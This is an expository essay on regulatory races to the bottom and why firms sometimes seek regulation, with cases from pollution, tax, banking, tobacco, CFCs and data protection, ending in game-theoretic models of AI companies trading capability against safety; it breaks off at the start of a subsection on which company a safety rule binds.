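He did want federal action on pollution that crosses state lines, but thought existing law handled it badly. Federal limits on the pollution in local air gave states a reason to encourage tall chimneys, which carry pollution into neighbouring states. The country had two chimneys over 500 feet high in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

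Swire accepted the model's logic but rejected its assumptions. The model assumes that officials know how many factories a weaker rule would attract, how much wages would rise, how much dirtier the air would get and how residents value the trade-off. It also assumes that officials do what residents want. In practice, a few firms that face large costs lobby much harder than millions of people who each breathe slightly dirtier air, an imbalance that Olson described. Swire therefore expected states to protect the environment too little even without a prisoner's dilemma. Revesz answered that the same firms lobby the federal government, so the states' failures do not show that Congress would do better.

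Some historical evidence supports the older view. Swire gives the example of child labor in the early twentieth century, when northern states hesitated to restrict it for fear that factories would move south, where it was still legal. Congress eventually set a national minimum standard, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

### What states and countries have done

In *Facts Are Stubborn Things*, Saleska and Engel (1998) thought the lawyers had argued too long without evidence. Engel had already surveyed state officials, and a substantial minority said their state had relaxed environmental standards to attract or keep industry. Saleska and Engel scored 45 states by how often their regulators reported weakening, not adopting or not enforcing a standard for this reason. If Revesz was right, the states that competed hardest might have a dirtier environment, but they should have stronger economies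 to make up for it.

The competing states had dirtier water. The correlation between competing and water quality was −0.46 on a scale from −1 to 1, and −0.41 after adjusting for income and population. The study detected no link between competing and air quality. The competing states' economies grew no faster than those of other states between 1983 and 1992, and their output of durable goods grew more slowly.

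Earlier research on where firms build suggests why. The economist Timothy Bartik had estimated that a state which tightened its limits on airborne particles from the national average to the strictest third would lose at most 3.3% of its new plants, while a comparable rise in union membership would lose it 30% to 40%. If so, pollution rules had little effect on where firms built, and states gained little by weakening them. Saleska and Engel concluded that some officials behaved as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma when their state would have done better to be strict whatever its neighbours did. The regulators partly recognised this. In the survey, 59% called environmental rules very or fairly important to firms' choice of location, but as a group they ranked them last of five factors.

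States with weak economies may compete harder because they are weak, which would hide any benefit from competing. Saleska and Engel acknowledged this and said their data could miss small effects. Later research found that the dirtiest industries respond more than Bartik's figure suggests. The economist Michael Greenstone estimated in 2002 that American counties under stricter federal air rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to other counties between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, which is what a state official would fear.

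Other researchers have tested directly whether governments copy each other. The political scientist David Konisky found in 2007 that American states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws to follow the states they competed with, whether those states became stricter or more lenient. In 2013, Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati published a study of labor standards in 135 countries between 1985 and 2002, which found that a country's standards tended to fall when standards fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest in countries whose standards were already low. A government can therefore compete by sending out fewer inspectors, without repealing any laws.

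It is less clear that countries gain investment this way. The literature review in *Is Race to the bottom is modeled as Prisoner's dilemma?* (Sokolovskyi, 2020) cites a 2006 study that found no correlation between foreign investment and labor standards. Both findings could be true if governments, like some of the American regulators, act on an exaggerated fear of losing firms.

### When a strict market raises standards elsewhere

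Konisky's stricter neighbours fit what the political scientist David Vogel called trading up, or the California effect. If a large, rich market sets a strict product standard, firms elsewhere have to meet it to keep selling there. Having paid for the change, they have less reason to oppose the same standard at home, and may even welcome it because it burdens local rivals that haven't adapted. Other governments also see that firms can afford to meet the standard.

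Vogel's main example was car exhaust. Federal law allowed California to set stricter limits than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's and let the state go further, and in 1994 twelve eastern states and the District of Columbia said they would adopt California's new standards. But California needs federal permission to set its own limits. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked its authority to enforce several of its newest vehicle rules, and California sued.

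As Swire explained, trading up works for products but rarely for the way firms make them. California can test a car that arrives from Nevada, but it can't easily measure the smoke from the factory that built it, and courts usually strike down a state tariff on goods from a dirtier neighbour. Trading up also works only if buyers can't get the product across the border, which makes it hard for a small state to lead.

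Standards are most likely to rise when they apply to a product and the market with strict rules is too big for firms to give up. They are most likely to fall when they apply to how goods are made, plants can move cheaply, and much of the harm is done elsewhere. Oates and Schwab's balance is most plausible between these cases, where the harm stays local and residents understand it.

### A minimum tax

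Congress can end a race among American states by setting a national minimum standard. Countries, including the United States and China in their competition over AI, have no government above them, so they have to find a way to bind themselves.

Governments have competed longest over corporate tax. Sokolovskyi reports that the average rate in 171 countries fell from 29.4% in 2002 to 23.8% in 2018. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what governments want. If two governments care only about how much investment they attract, one's gain is the other's loss, so they can't both end up worse off. But if they care about revenue, both can lose. For example, if two countries each tax $100 million of profit at 25% and both cut the rate to 15%, each loses $10 million in revenue and neither attracts investment from the other.

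In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, and the first of them began applying it in 2024. Suppose such a company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%. That country may collect the remaining $10 million itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its headquarters can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can. The company pays $15 million in each case (slightly less if it has many staff or buildings there). The low-tax country therefore gains almost nothing by staying at 5%, and it loses the $10 million to other countries if it doesn't collect the top-up itself.

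Many low-tax places have responded as this design intends. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from the minimum tax, despite earlier worries that companies would leave. Ireland expects €5 billion from it next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

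The United States has since won an exemption for its companies. On 5 January 2026 the 147 countries and jurisdictions that negotiate the rules through the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, agreed on a "side-by-side" arrangement (TaxProf Blog, *OECD Press Release and Webinar*, 2026). Other countries will no longer collect a top-up from groups with an American parent, on the grounds that American law already taxes their profits robustly (Mayer Brown, 2026). These groups must still pay domestic top-up taxes where they operate, and the full rules apply to them for 2024 and 2025 (Grant Thornton). The United States had pressed for the exemption during disputes over tariffs and digital taxes, and some EU members were still objecting in December 2025 (A&O Shearman).

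The American system is easier to satisfy because it pools a company's foreign profits. Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25% and another $100 million in a country with no tax. The United States charges 12.6% on the total, or $25.2 million, and subtracts a credit for 90% of the foreign tax, or $22.5 million. The company then owes the United States $2.7 million. The ordinary minimum tax would have taken $15 million from the untaxed profit. A country with no domestic top-up tax can therefore attract American companies again, which the original design would have prevented.

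Speck also asks whether countries will now compete through tax incentives. The January package allows some incentives tied to payroll or to spending on real operations. Revesz predicted this shift for American states. But a country that has to attract factories and jobs offers less to companies that only move profits on paper.

### Bank capital

A bank with more capital, meaning money from its shareholders, can absorb larger losses before it fails. Banks often prefer to borrow instead because borrowing is cheaper. When a large bank fails, taxpayers and foreign banks bear part of the loss. A country that lets its banks operate with little capital therefore helps them win business and shifts some of the risk to other countries.

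In 1988 bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries met in Basel, Switzerland, and agreed that international banks should hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. American and British officials pushed for this partly because Japanese banks held less capital and were undercutting American and British ones. The Basel committee raised the requirements after the 2008 financial crisis. It has no legal power, so each country has to write the rules into its own law, and the committee can only report on those that don't.

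The last part of the post-crisis package, agreed in 2017, is still not fully in force in December 2026. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned hard against it, and in March 2026 the regulators proposed rules that would leave the largest banks needing slightly less capital than before. Britain postponed its rules by a year, to January 2027, saying it wanted to know what the United States would do. The European Union applied most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks until 2027 so that its banks would not be at a disadvantage.

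Britain and the EU are behaving as in the assurance game. They seem willing to apply the rules if the United States does, but not to go far ahead of it. The Basel agreement has no penalty for delay, whereas a country that fails to collect the minimum tax can lose the revenue to another government.

### A charge at the border

The EU can impose its carbon border charge without other governments' agreement. European makers of steel and cement have to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, while many foreign rivals pay nothing for their emissions. For years the EU kept its own firms competitive by giving them most of their permits free. It is now withdrawing the free permits and charging importers instead.

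Suppose making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and a permit to emit one tonne costs €75. A European mill that buys all its permits pays €150 per tonne of steel. Once the charge applies in full, an importer also pays €150, minus any carbon price the maker has paid at home. A rival that pays no carbon price at home then loses its advantage in Europe. Its government also has a new reason to introduce a carbon price, because it can then keep money that would otherwise go to the EU.

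The EU's carbon border charge took effect in January 2026 for imports of cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. It is being phased in as the EU withdraws free emission permits from its own producers, starting with 2.5% in 2026 and reaching 100% in 2034. Importers already owe the charge on 2026 imports, but the EU will not start selling the certificates they need to pay it until February 2027.

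The EU's carbon border charge extends trading up from products to the way firms make them, and it meets the obstacles Swire described. Importers have to document emissions inside someone else's factory, and the EU uses default figures when they can't. Russia challenged the charge at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India calls it protectionist. The charge also protects European firms only at home, because when they export they still compete with rivals that pay no carbon price. But Turkey, which sells a lot of steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to set up its own carbon market. It had been planning one for years, and the border charge gave it a reason to move faster.

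## Why some firms ask to be regulated

Firms may ask for a rule for either of two reasons. The rule may end a race that hurts all of them. In the ten-firm example, an enforced rule would raise every firm's payoff from 0 to 6. Or the rule may hurt their rivals more than it hurts them. Car makers that had already met California's exhaust limits, for example, had some reason to welcome the same limits elsewhere, because rivals that hadn't adapted would have to catch up. A company will usually give the first reason in public whichever one it has, so we can learn little about its motive from the request.

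### Raising rivals' costs

Suppose a government makes every firm in an industry pay for a safety test that costs $100,000 a year. The test adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells a million units, and $2 for one that sells 50,000. If the market needs the small firms' output, the price has to rise by about $2 to keep them in business, and the large firm then earns about $1.90 more on every unit it still sells. The large firm can therefore gain from the rule even if the test protects nobody.

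*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with a price war. A firm that cuts its price to drive out rivals loses money now and may never get it back, while a firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they all stay in business, because the rivals sell less. It can do this through product standards or an industry-wide wage agreement. The wage agreement raises costs more for firms that rely on labor than for firms that rely on machines.

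In their model, one large firm sets the price and many small firms follow it. A rule is sure to pay for the large firm if the price it can get for its present output rises by more than its own average cost. That price rises by this fraction of the increase in the small firms' cost of making another unit:

1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × s))

Here σ is the large firm's market share, ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and s is the percentage by which the small firms raise output when the price rises by 1%. If σ is 0.5, ε is 0.5 and s is 2, the fraction is two thirds. A rule that adds $1.50 to the small firms' costs then raises the price by $1, and the large firm gains if its own costs rise by less than $1. If ε is 2 instead, the price rises by only 50 cents.

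Buyers usually lose, because they pay more for the same thing. They may gain if the rule also makes the product worth more to them, so a firm's use of this strategy does not prove that the rule is bad.

### Regulation that an industry acquires

The best-known statement of the cynical view comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can ask a government for subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers over subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it.

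His example was the American limit on oil imports, which cost consumers $5 billion a year or more. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refinery.

He also studied the weight limits that American states had placed on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states set tighter limits where railroads mostly carried goods short distances, the trips on which trucks competed best. They set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, so the railroads did not always get the limits they wanted.

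People now call this regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain, and critics accuse AI companies that ask for rules of pursuing it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. An article on ProMarket puts overclaiming first among Stigler's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a milder view, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do good on balance can still favor large firms. An established drug company can absorb the cost of safety trials more easily than a small innovator can, and many small American banks closed after the 2010 reforms that aimed to make banks safer.

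### Cigarettes and the fear of smoking

The American cigarette industry has had rules of both kinds. In the early 1950s, as evidence linking smoking to cancer accumulated, cigarette makers advertised their own brands as less harmful than others. Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*, explains why they did this even though it hurt the industry. Suppose such an advertisement costs the industry $100 million in profit by frightening some smokers into smoking less, but brings the advertiser $20 million from smokers who switch brands. A firm with 10% of the market bears $10 million of the loss, for a net gain of $10 million. A firm with 40% bears $40 million, for a net loss of $20 million. Small firms therefore had the most to gain from reminding people that smoking was dangerous.

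Between 1952 and 1954 such advertising helped cause the fastest fall in cigarette sales between the Great Depression and the 1980s. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then issued guides that removed nearly all health claims from cigarette advertisements, because nobody could prove them. From 1957 to 1960 it tolerated advertisements that gave figures for tar and nicotine. Companies competed to have the lowest numbers, and the average tar and nicotine in the cigarettes people bought fell by more than a third. In 1960 the FTC persuaded the companies to stop advertising the figures, and the decline slowed until the FTC reversed its policy later in the decade.

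Calfee thinks the two interventions harmed smokers and may have helped the manufacturers. The interventions ended a race that hurt the industry but, like a price war, benefited customers. They also took away the small firms' best way to compete with the large ones. Tobacco shares recovered when the health advertising stopped, and the large firms gained more than the small ones.

Calfee probably overestimated what smokers lost when the tar competition ended. Smokers of low-tar cigarettes tend to inhale more deeply or smoke more, and the US National Cancer Institute concluded in 2001 that lower tar readings had brought no clear benefit to public health. The constant reminders that smoking was dangerous may have helped smokers more than the filters did.

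### The 1971 ban on broadcast advertising

By the 1960s six companies sold over 99% of American cigarettes and advertised heavily on television. An executive at Philip Morris said the purpose was to get smokers to change brands rather than to create new smokers. Tobacco executives had an obvious reason to say that, but *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (Gallet, 1999) also found that advertising had no significant effect on total demand and made the companies compete harder. If so, the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, and all would have saved money if they had stopped together.

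From 1968, giving up television advertising became more attractive to the cigarette companies. Federal regulators had required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give free time to the case against smoking, and the stations gave about $50 million worth a year. Doron, in *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, reports that cigarette consumption per person fell by 2.6% a year while these messages ran. A company that stopped advertising on its own would have lost customers, and the messages would have continued as long as its rivals kept advertising. If all six companies had agreed to stop, they would have risked an antitrust case.

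In July 1969 the cigarette industry's spokesman told the Senate that the companies would stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if Congress exempted them from the antitrust laws. The companies rejected the broadcasters' plan to phase out the commercials more slowly, over four years. Congress instead banned the commercials from 2 January 1971, and the free anti-smoking messages ended with them. Doron reports that the companies spent $80 million less on advertising in 1971 than in 1970, and that cigarette sales grew by 2.5% a year over the next five years. He concludes that the regulation served the industry even though the industry did not control the regulators.

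The rise in sales is weaker evidence than it looks, because the population was growing and consumption per person rose only slightly. Tremblay and Tremblay, in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, argue that such a ban reduces smoking because it weakens competition, which raises prices.

Whether the companies' profits rose is disputed. In 1968 the stockbroker Smith Barney estimated that a ban would have raised that year's earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by over 60% at the smaller Liggett & Myers and Lorillard. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) found that competition was weaker and profits were higher after the ban than before it. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* (Iwasaki and Tremblay, 2009) estimated that the gap between the industry's actual spending and the lowest cost of making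 its sales fell by about half after the ban. It also found that costs for the industry as a whole would have been lowest with no broadcast advertising.

Studies of share prices have reached different conclusions about whether the ban benefited the companies. An event study measures how far a company's shares move, relative to the market, on days when news about a rule comes out. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found in 1988 that the companies benefited, but Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, found no such gain. Wooster and Gallet (2005), in *Settling the Smoke*, found unusual price movements around 23 regulatory dates between 1964 and 1971, and these movements varied with a company's market share and its reliance on television. The method works poorly when investors already expect a rule, and anyone who had read Smith Barney's report might have bought the shares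 in 1968.

Even if the companies did gain, the relief may have been short. Qi (2013), in *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, reports that the companies' advertising spending fell sharply after the ban but passed its old level within five years. In his model, 74% of the increase after the ban comes from industry dynamics, meaning changes in the companies' positions and choices as they compete, and 26% from learning, probably about how to sell cigarettes without television. Doron's figures show spending still below its earlier average five years later, but he may have left out coupons and payments to retailers, which became the main form of cigarette marketing. Revesz's warning about American states applies here too, since competitors who can no longer compete in one way will look for another.

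The ban also protected the six companies from newcomers, who would have struggled to become known without national advertising. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers stuck to their brands more after 1971. When Quebec banned advertising aimed at children, older cereal brands took market share from newer ones, according to *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry*.

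### The tobacco settlement

In June 1997 the largest cigarette companies agreed to settle lawsuits by most American states in return for legal protection. They would pay the states a fixed amount on every pack sold, rising to 62 cents. Bulow and Klemperer (*The Tobacco Deal*, 1998) calculated that this would cut sales by about 12% and the companies' $8 billion in yearly profits by only about $1 billion, while raising $13 billion for the government. A company that raised its price by 62 cents alone would have lost its customers, but under the settlement all the companies would raise their prices together. Bulow and Klemperer call the arrangement collusion, and say it would clearly have been illegal if the companies had made it by themselves.

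The companies also gave up Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man, their best-known advertising characters, after the first day of talks. Bulow and Klemperer think this cost the companies little, because they were already spending most of the profit from new smokers on competing to attract those smokers.

The deal needed approval from Congress, which never gave it. In November 1998 the companies and the remaining states signed a smaller one, with payments that would settle at about 35 cents a pack. Counting similar deals that four states had already made, a company outside the settlement would have had an advantage of about 40 cents on a product that cost 20 cents to make. The signatories closed that gap in two ways:

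- Small companies that signed paid nothing on sales up to 125% of their 1997 level.
- Companies that didn't sign had to put the same amount per pack into a fund against future claims. Because they couldn't deduct it from their taxes, they would have to raise their prices by about 55 cents, leaving them 20 cents worse off than the signatories.

Any state that did not pass a law imposing the second condition risked losing its whole share of the money. A company founded in 1999, which had harmed nobody before the settlement, therefore faced a higher cost per pack than the companies whose cigarettes had made people ill. The first condition benefited existing small companies but gave them little reason to grow.

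Liggett, the smallest of the five main companies, argued that its earlier settlement with the states exempted it from paying into the fund even if it didn't sign. Philip Morris agreed to pay Liggett $150 million to sign, and another $150 million for three brands worth about half that.

Higher prices do reduce smoking, so the public gained something from the settlement. Smokers paid for nearly all of it.

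### Du Pont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Du Pont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years, but in September 1986 it came out in favor of international ones. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In March 1988 Du Pont said it would stop making them.

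The ten-firm dilemma can't explain this change, because the damage fell on everyone and CFC makers as a group did better by continuing to make CFCs. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that Du Pont expected to profit from the substitutes. These would cost several times as much as CFCs, and Du Pont had dropped most of its research on them around 1980 because customers wouldn't pay that much. In the notation of the safeguard, c was high and v was close to zero. A ban on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, which fewer companies could make.

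This explanation is incomplete. Du Pont had no substitute ready for sale in 1986, and its British rival ICI opened a plant for the main new refrigerant at about the same time as Du Pont. Du Pont also had reason to fear a law that restricted only American producers, as the 1978 American ban on CFCs in most spray cans had done. An international agreement would put its foreign rivals under the same limits. The scientific evidence against CFCs was also getting stronger, which mattered because Du Pont might one day face lawsuits. Whatever its motives, the rule restricted Du Pont more than anyone else and protected people who never bought its products.

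### Data protection in Europe

A rule can favor large firms that never asked for it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, enforced since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Large American technology companies had lobbied against parts of it.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 websites used outside suppliers for advertising, audience measurement and other services. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones such as Google, and the standard index of market concentration rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

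The effect on new products seems to have been larger. Rebecca Janßen and three colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law led about a third of them to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop, so we can't count all of them as a loss.

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called for more countries to adopt rules like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). His company had already paid to comply with the GDPR, and any rival that wanted to expand would have to pay too.

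### Telling the two motives apart

Four observations help to show which reason is at work.

Whether a rule binds the firm proposing it as tightly as its rivals depends more on the cost per unit than on the wording. The $100,000 test applies to every firm, but it costs a small firm twenty times as much per unit as a large one.

**Whether it exempts existing products.** Suppose a government requires the $2 safeguard only in new factories. A newcomer then has costs of $12 a unit and can charge 50 cents more than existing firms, so it enters only if their price reaches $11.50. Existing firms, with costs of $10, can earn up to $1.50 a unit without attracting competition, and each unit they sell still does $5 of harm. American air pollution law has long set stricter federal limits for new power plants than for old ones, which has given companies a reason to keep old plants running.

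A rule that ends a harmful race should keep careless firms from entering the market without deterring careful ones. A drop in the number of new firms is a bad sign only if the firms that stay away would have met the standard.

One test of a firm's request for regulation is whether the people who bear the harm also want the rule. If the harm falls only on outsiders, the industry has no dilemma to escape, so a firm that asks for a rule must have another reason. But outsiders can be wrong about a rule. Anti-smoking members of Congress celebrated the 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, which also ended the anti-smoking messages that were persuading people to smoke less.

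| Rule | Cost to large firms compared with rivals | Existing products | Entry | People who bore the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette advertising ban, 1971 | Same ban, but known brands needed advertising less | Stayed on sale | Probably harder | Campaigners welcomed it |
| Tobacco settlement, 1998 | Lower than for firms that didn't sign | Small signatories paid nothing on most existing sales | Harder by design | Most health groups had refused to negotiate in 1997 |
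| CFC phase-out | Largest for Du Pont, the biggest producer | Banned in stages | Harder, because substitutes were more difficult to make | Environmental groups wanted it |
| EU data protection law | Lower per user | Covered | Far fewer new apps | Privacy groups wanted it |

When these signs conflict, a government can change the proposal and see whether the firm still supports it. For example, it could replace the $100,000 test with a fee of 20 cents a unit that pays for public inspectors, and apply the safeguard to old factories as well as new ones. A firm that wants to end a race to cut corners would still get what it asked for, but one that wanted to burden its rivals would lose its advantage and probably object.

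## Models of AI companies racing on capability and safety

In most of the cases so far, a careless firm harmed other people and stayed in business. Models of AI companies usually assume that an AI disaster would end the careless developer's profits along with its rivals', which gives each company a selfish reason to be careful. Whether that reason outweighs the advantage of being ahead depends on how large the risk is, what the companies know about each other, and whether they can respond to what they see.

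### A single race to the finish

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

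Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its system more likely to fail. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

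The table gives the chance of disaster for the same μ and e when teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when there are more teams and when teams know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the runner-up divided by e, the level of enmity. This is the highest safety level at which the runner-up can't overtake it by taking more risk, so a tiny lead means almost no safety. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose the same safety level whether the race is close or easy. Less enmity reduces the danger in every case. When e is 0.5, the 60% in the table falls to 20%.

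Adding teams can reduce the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row was close to the truth, because researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that compare test scores after every release are probably closer to the last row.

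The model leaves out time, so each team chooses its safety level once and can't see a rival cutting corners and respond. Knowing about rivals can therefore only encourage a team to take risks, not help it hold them to a promise.

### Two companies that can change speed

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when companies that care only about profit would slow AI development without a government making them. In their model, companies can watch each other and change course at any moment. The economists wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026.

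Two companies each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and a company's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow with its distance from the threshold. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

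Each unit of capability a company adds per year raises its annual profit growth by α, and each unit its rival adds lowers it by β, with α larger than β. A company that races adds one unit a year, and a company that paces adds g units. Suppose g = 0.5, α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. If both companies race, each one's profit grows by 20% − 10% = 10% a year. If both pace, it grows by 5%, so slowing down together lowers each company's growth by 5 points, or (1 − g)(α − β). A company that slows down alone loses 10 points, or (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before.

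Fudenberg and Koh use these two costs as cut-offs for the effective hazard in their main result. The effective hazard is the constant yearly risk that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not pacing forever |
| Between the two | 5% to 10% | Both racing and pacing |
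| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% | Pacing, but not racing whatever the other does |

The lower cut-off is the effective hazard λ at which pacing forever and racing forever are worth the same. If companies discount future profit at rate r, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) when both companies pace forever and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) when both race forever. Racing is worth more if λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β). A company can also guarantee itself at least the racing value whatever its rival does. It can never fall behind while it races, so it faces the same risk as if both raced and earns at least as much. Therefore, no threat or promise can make a company pace forever when λ is below the lower cut-off.

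Suppose r = 15% and the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. The next table gives a company's value, in years of current profit, if both companies start at the threshold and never change speed.

| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Races while the rival paces | Paces while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 12.5 | 33.3 | 5.6 |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 3.7 |

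The 8% row is a prisoner's dilemma, but these companies can see each other and change speed. If one starts to race, it won't keep the 12.5 for long, because its rival will race too and both will end up with about 7.7. If each company expects that response, both pace. If each expects the other to race regardless, both race. The risk depends on the more advanced company, so one that slows down alone loses business and does almost nothing for safety. The outcome therefore depends on what the companies expect of each other, as in the assurance game.

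At 12%, a company no longer gains by racing, even against a rival that paces. A race between the two also stops being stable, because a company that is slightly ahead can remove the danger for both by pacing until its rival catches up. That company values those safe months more than the lead it gives up.

Even when pacing is an equilibrium, companies already far above the threshold may not slow down, because they would lose growth during a pause and the danger would continue until safety caught up. With the 8% hazard, two evenly matched companies would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 2.3 years.

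Faster progress on safety helps, because pacing then gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall to 2% and 4%, and a hazard of 8% moves from the middle zone into the zone where only pacing survives. But the companies in the model can't speed up this progress, since the threshold rises at the same speed however much they spend.

### Models that rivals cannot see

Companies often use an AI model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay of L years during which a rival can't see a new model. A company can then race in secret, and by the time its rival finds out, the company has a lead of L(1 − g) that the rival can't win back.

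With the 8% hazard, racing that stays secret for L years is worth 12.5 − 4.8e^(−0.08L), while pacing is worth 10. The companies can therefore keep pacing only if L is at most about eight years. If the hazard is closer to the lower cut-off, a much shorter period of secrecy is enough to end the pacing.

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
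| 7% | 4.7 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | Any |

All the companies racing remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model more knowledge meant more danger. But in that model each company chooses only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. When companies can respond to each other, a company that knows its rival would notice if it sped up has a reason to keep to the agreed speed.

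Delay also postpones the danger, because the model assumes that a hidden AI system earns nothing and harms nobody until its release. A company whose internal systems could do damage or speed up its research would be more dangerous than the table indicates.

### What the companies do not count

Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as the end of the companies' profits. They note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also counted the losses to society. This matters most when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 3% a year, both companies prefer racing together (12.5) to pacing together (10), so they face no dilemma and would reject a rule that slowed them down. Yet the chance of a disaster within ten years would be about 26%, and everyone else would bear that risk, like the people downstream of the ten polluting factories.

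In the model, the companies also agree on how large the hazard is, which real companies do not. Suppose one believes it is 3% and the other 8%. The first races whatever the other does. The second would prefer that both pace, but it does better to race against a rival that won't slow down, so both race. This is the same as the earlier case in which only one of two firms has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but both end up careless.

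The model assumes that no third company can enter. If one entered and raced, its capability would soon set the risk for everybody, and the first two would be giving up growth without lowering that risk. The model also treats development as free. In reality, racing requires huge spending on computers, so the growth a company gives up by pacing is probably worth less than it is in the model.

### Which company a safety rule binds

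Often one company, the provider, builds a general-purpose AI model, and another, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening. A legislator who wants safer products has to decide which company to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe.

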